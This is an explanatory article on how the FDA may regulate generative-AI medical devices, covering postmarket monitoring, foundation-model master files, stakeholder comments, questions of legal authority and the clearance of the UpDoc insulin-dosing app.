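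The argument is fairly strong for products whose errors do little harm. If an app occasionally recommends the wrong cream for a rash, reviewers can find the pattern and the maker can correct it. The argument is much weaker for insulin advice, because monitoring finds a dangerous error only after a patient has received it. Reviewing one conversation in a hundred could also miss a rare error for a long time. The FDA could sensibly use its own consequence axis to limit the trade, but it has not yet said where it would set the limit.

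Lenz doubted that the FDA would go through with it. Existing guidance allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. Lenz also thought the monitoring proposals might need new legal authority, unlike the proposals for testing before sale.

Medical device makers may not welcome monitoring requirements. In comments on an earlier FDA consultation, the trade group AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring rules for AI devices, MedTech Dive reported. It wanted the FDA to rely on existing quality requirements and adjust them to each product's risk. That position would allow closer monitoring of a risky LLM device, but not a standard program that every maker must follow.

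### When the model belongs to someone else

A small company might rent access to an LLM from a large AI developer, which could update the model without regard to the company's tests. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether running a standard test every night would be enough to detect an unannounced change. The agency has now asked for comments on this problem, including on what contracts and technical controls a device maker should have.

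Makers can already use a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and how the maker will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. But nobody can describe in advance what next year's model will do differently. A company could commit to repeating its original benchmarks after each update, but the FDA would still have to decide how much a model can change before it becomes, in effect, a new device.

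The paper also describes a voluntary "master file" for foundation models. An AI developer would send the FDA confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to the file in their own applications with the developer's permission. Hall Render lists possible contents, including:

- the model's architecture and the origins of its training data
- its known failures and its results on health care benchmarks, including for subgroups of patients
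- its safeguards
- the developer's commitments about updates
- whether audit logs are available

A master file would not authorize the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

This could solve a problem for device makers, who cannot tell the FDA how a model was trained if its developer will not tell them. It would also spare the agency from reviewing the same model again for each product. But AI developers have little reason to take part. The paper acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose", and a promise to announce updates could restrict how they run a service with many nonmedical customers. Innolitics thinks a file could help a developer attract medical companies. That seems most plausible if several developers offer similar models and device makers can easily switch between them.

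### The comments and the question of authority

Comments closed on October 19, 2026. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that patients, health care providers and device companies had all responded. They disagreed about who should be held responsible for errors and how the FDA should use its framework.

The Chamber wanted the two axes to guide how much evidence and monitoring a device needs, not to become an unofficial classification system that determined a product's route through review. It also asked for objective criteria and worked examples, because otherwise small differences in how manufacturers describe similar products could lead to large differences in regulation, and companies might design around the boundaries instead of reducing risk.

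That incentive already exists at the edge of the device definition, where a small difference can decide whether a tool needs FDA review at all. A smoother scale for devices would not remove this jump in requirements, but it might make the jump less damaging if a low-risk tool just inside the definition needed only modest evidence.

The Chamber also argued that software for patients should not automatically count as higher risk. It contrasted a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is fair, and the consequence axis can already account for it. But it does not address the FDA's concern that patients are less able to notice a mistake, which fully applies to the second tool.

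Doctors' groups have generally accepted a role for the FDA. The AMA called for risk-based oversight that would protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. In an earlier round of comments, the American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its pathways for generative products, while AdvaMed considered the agency's existing powers sufficient (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

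Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work and worry about confusion between regulators. States license doctors, so a federal test modeled on medical licensing could seem to intrude on the states' role.

The objection is not very strong against the tests themselves. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease meets the definition of a device even if a doctor could do the same job, and the FDA can ask for evidence that it works. Calling that evidence a competency assessment does not make it a license. The objection is stronger if the software practices autonomously, since a state might also want to decide who or what may prescribe drugs there. It is also stronger if the FDA makes continued sale depend on regular re-examination, for which Lenz thought the agency might need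 new powers.

According to Reuter's article, the FDA was still planning to develop a policy on generative devices in early November. Covington warned that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but its main guidance documents came years later. Meanwhile, it made policy through individual decisions. It authorized the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, several years before Congress wrote them into law. Companies with generative products will therefore study any device the FDA clears, and the most relevant one so far is UpDoc, an insulin app.

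### The UpDoc clearance

UpDoc is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA received its 510(k) application on September 29, 2025, and cleared the app on December 23 (K253281). On June 25, 2026, the company announced clearance of what it called the first medical device software to use patient-facing LLMs, McGuireWoods reported.

Neither of the FDA's two main public documents on the clearance mentions an LLM. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" and a separate "Clinical Service". Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* links these services to a patent that describes an LLM conducting the conversation while a clinical algorithm determines the dose. Innolitics had to assume that the product in the company's announcement was the one the FDA cleared in December.

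Before a patient uses the app, a health professional enters a treatment plan that specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets, the rules for changing the dose and what to do about certain symptoms. The patient then reports readings, meals, doses and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking. The software calculates the next dose "based solely on" the professional's plan, according to the company's summary in the clearance file (FDA (2025)). Unless the plan says otherwise, a single adjustment cannot exceed 20%.

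Suppose a patient says, "I was one-forty this morning, and I feel a bit dizzy." If the patent describes the product accurately, the LLM turns this into a glucose reading of 140 and a report of dizziness. Fixed rules then determine the app's response. The reading alone might call for more insulin, but if the plan has no instruction for dizziness, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The company says that UpDoc does not interpret or diagnose symptoms.

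This design greatly reduces what the LLM can get wrong, but the LLM could still cause harm. If it recorded "one-forty" as 240, the system would apply its rules to the wrong number. If the patient described the dizziness in an unusual way, the LLM might miss it, and the lock would not engage. The public documents report successful software, cybersecurity and usability testing, but give no error rate for spoken or typed conversations.

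UpDoc needed no clinical study. The company compared the app with d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator already on the market, and presented the conversation as a new way to enter data. The FDA also authorized a change control plan, which lets the company add languages, insulin products and ways of entering data. Every change must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning the same information always produces the same dose. The plan does not list replacing the model behind the conversation among its changes.

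The clearance seems to contradict a September 2026 MedTech Dive report that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* likewise found that the FDA did not appear to have authorized a generative device. One explanation is that the FDA's documents do not indicate that UpDoc uses an LLM, so a search of them would not identify it as generative.

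Another explanation is that the FDA's 2024 discussion document reserved the term for devices in which generative AI is "integral" to the output or functionality. The LLM in UpDoc is arguably not integral, because the dose comes from fixed rules and patients can enter their data without a conversation. It is also reasonable to argue that the LLM is integral, because the company lists conversational data collection among the key differences from d-Nav. Both reports are accurate if they mean that no authorized device is known to let generative AI make the medical decision, but they are too broad if they mean that no authorized device contains an LLM.

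Another company could use UpDoc as a model for a product in which an LLM talks to patients and a professional's plan determines the treatment. UpDoc would help much less with the earlier example, an app whose LLM chooses the insulin dose itself. The FDA would probably find that such an app raises safety questions that neither UpDoc nor d-Nav did, and the maker might have to support a De Novo request with clinical evidence. Until the FDA decides what that evidence should include, many companies will find it cheaper to leave the medical decision to fixed rules.
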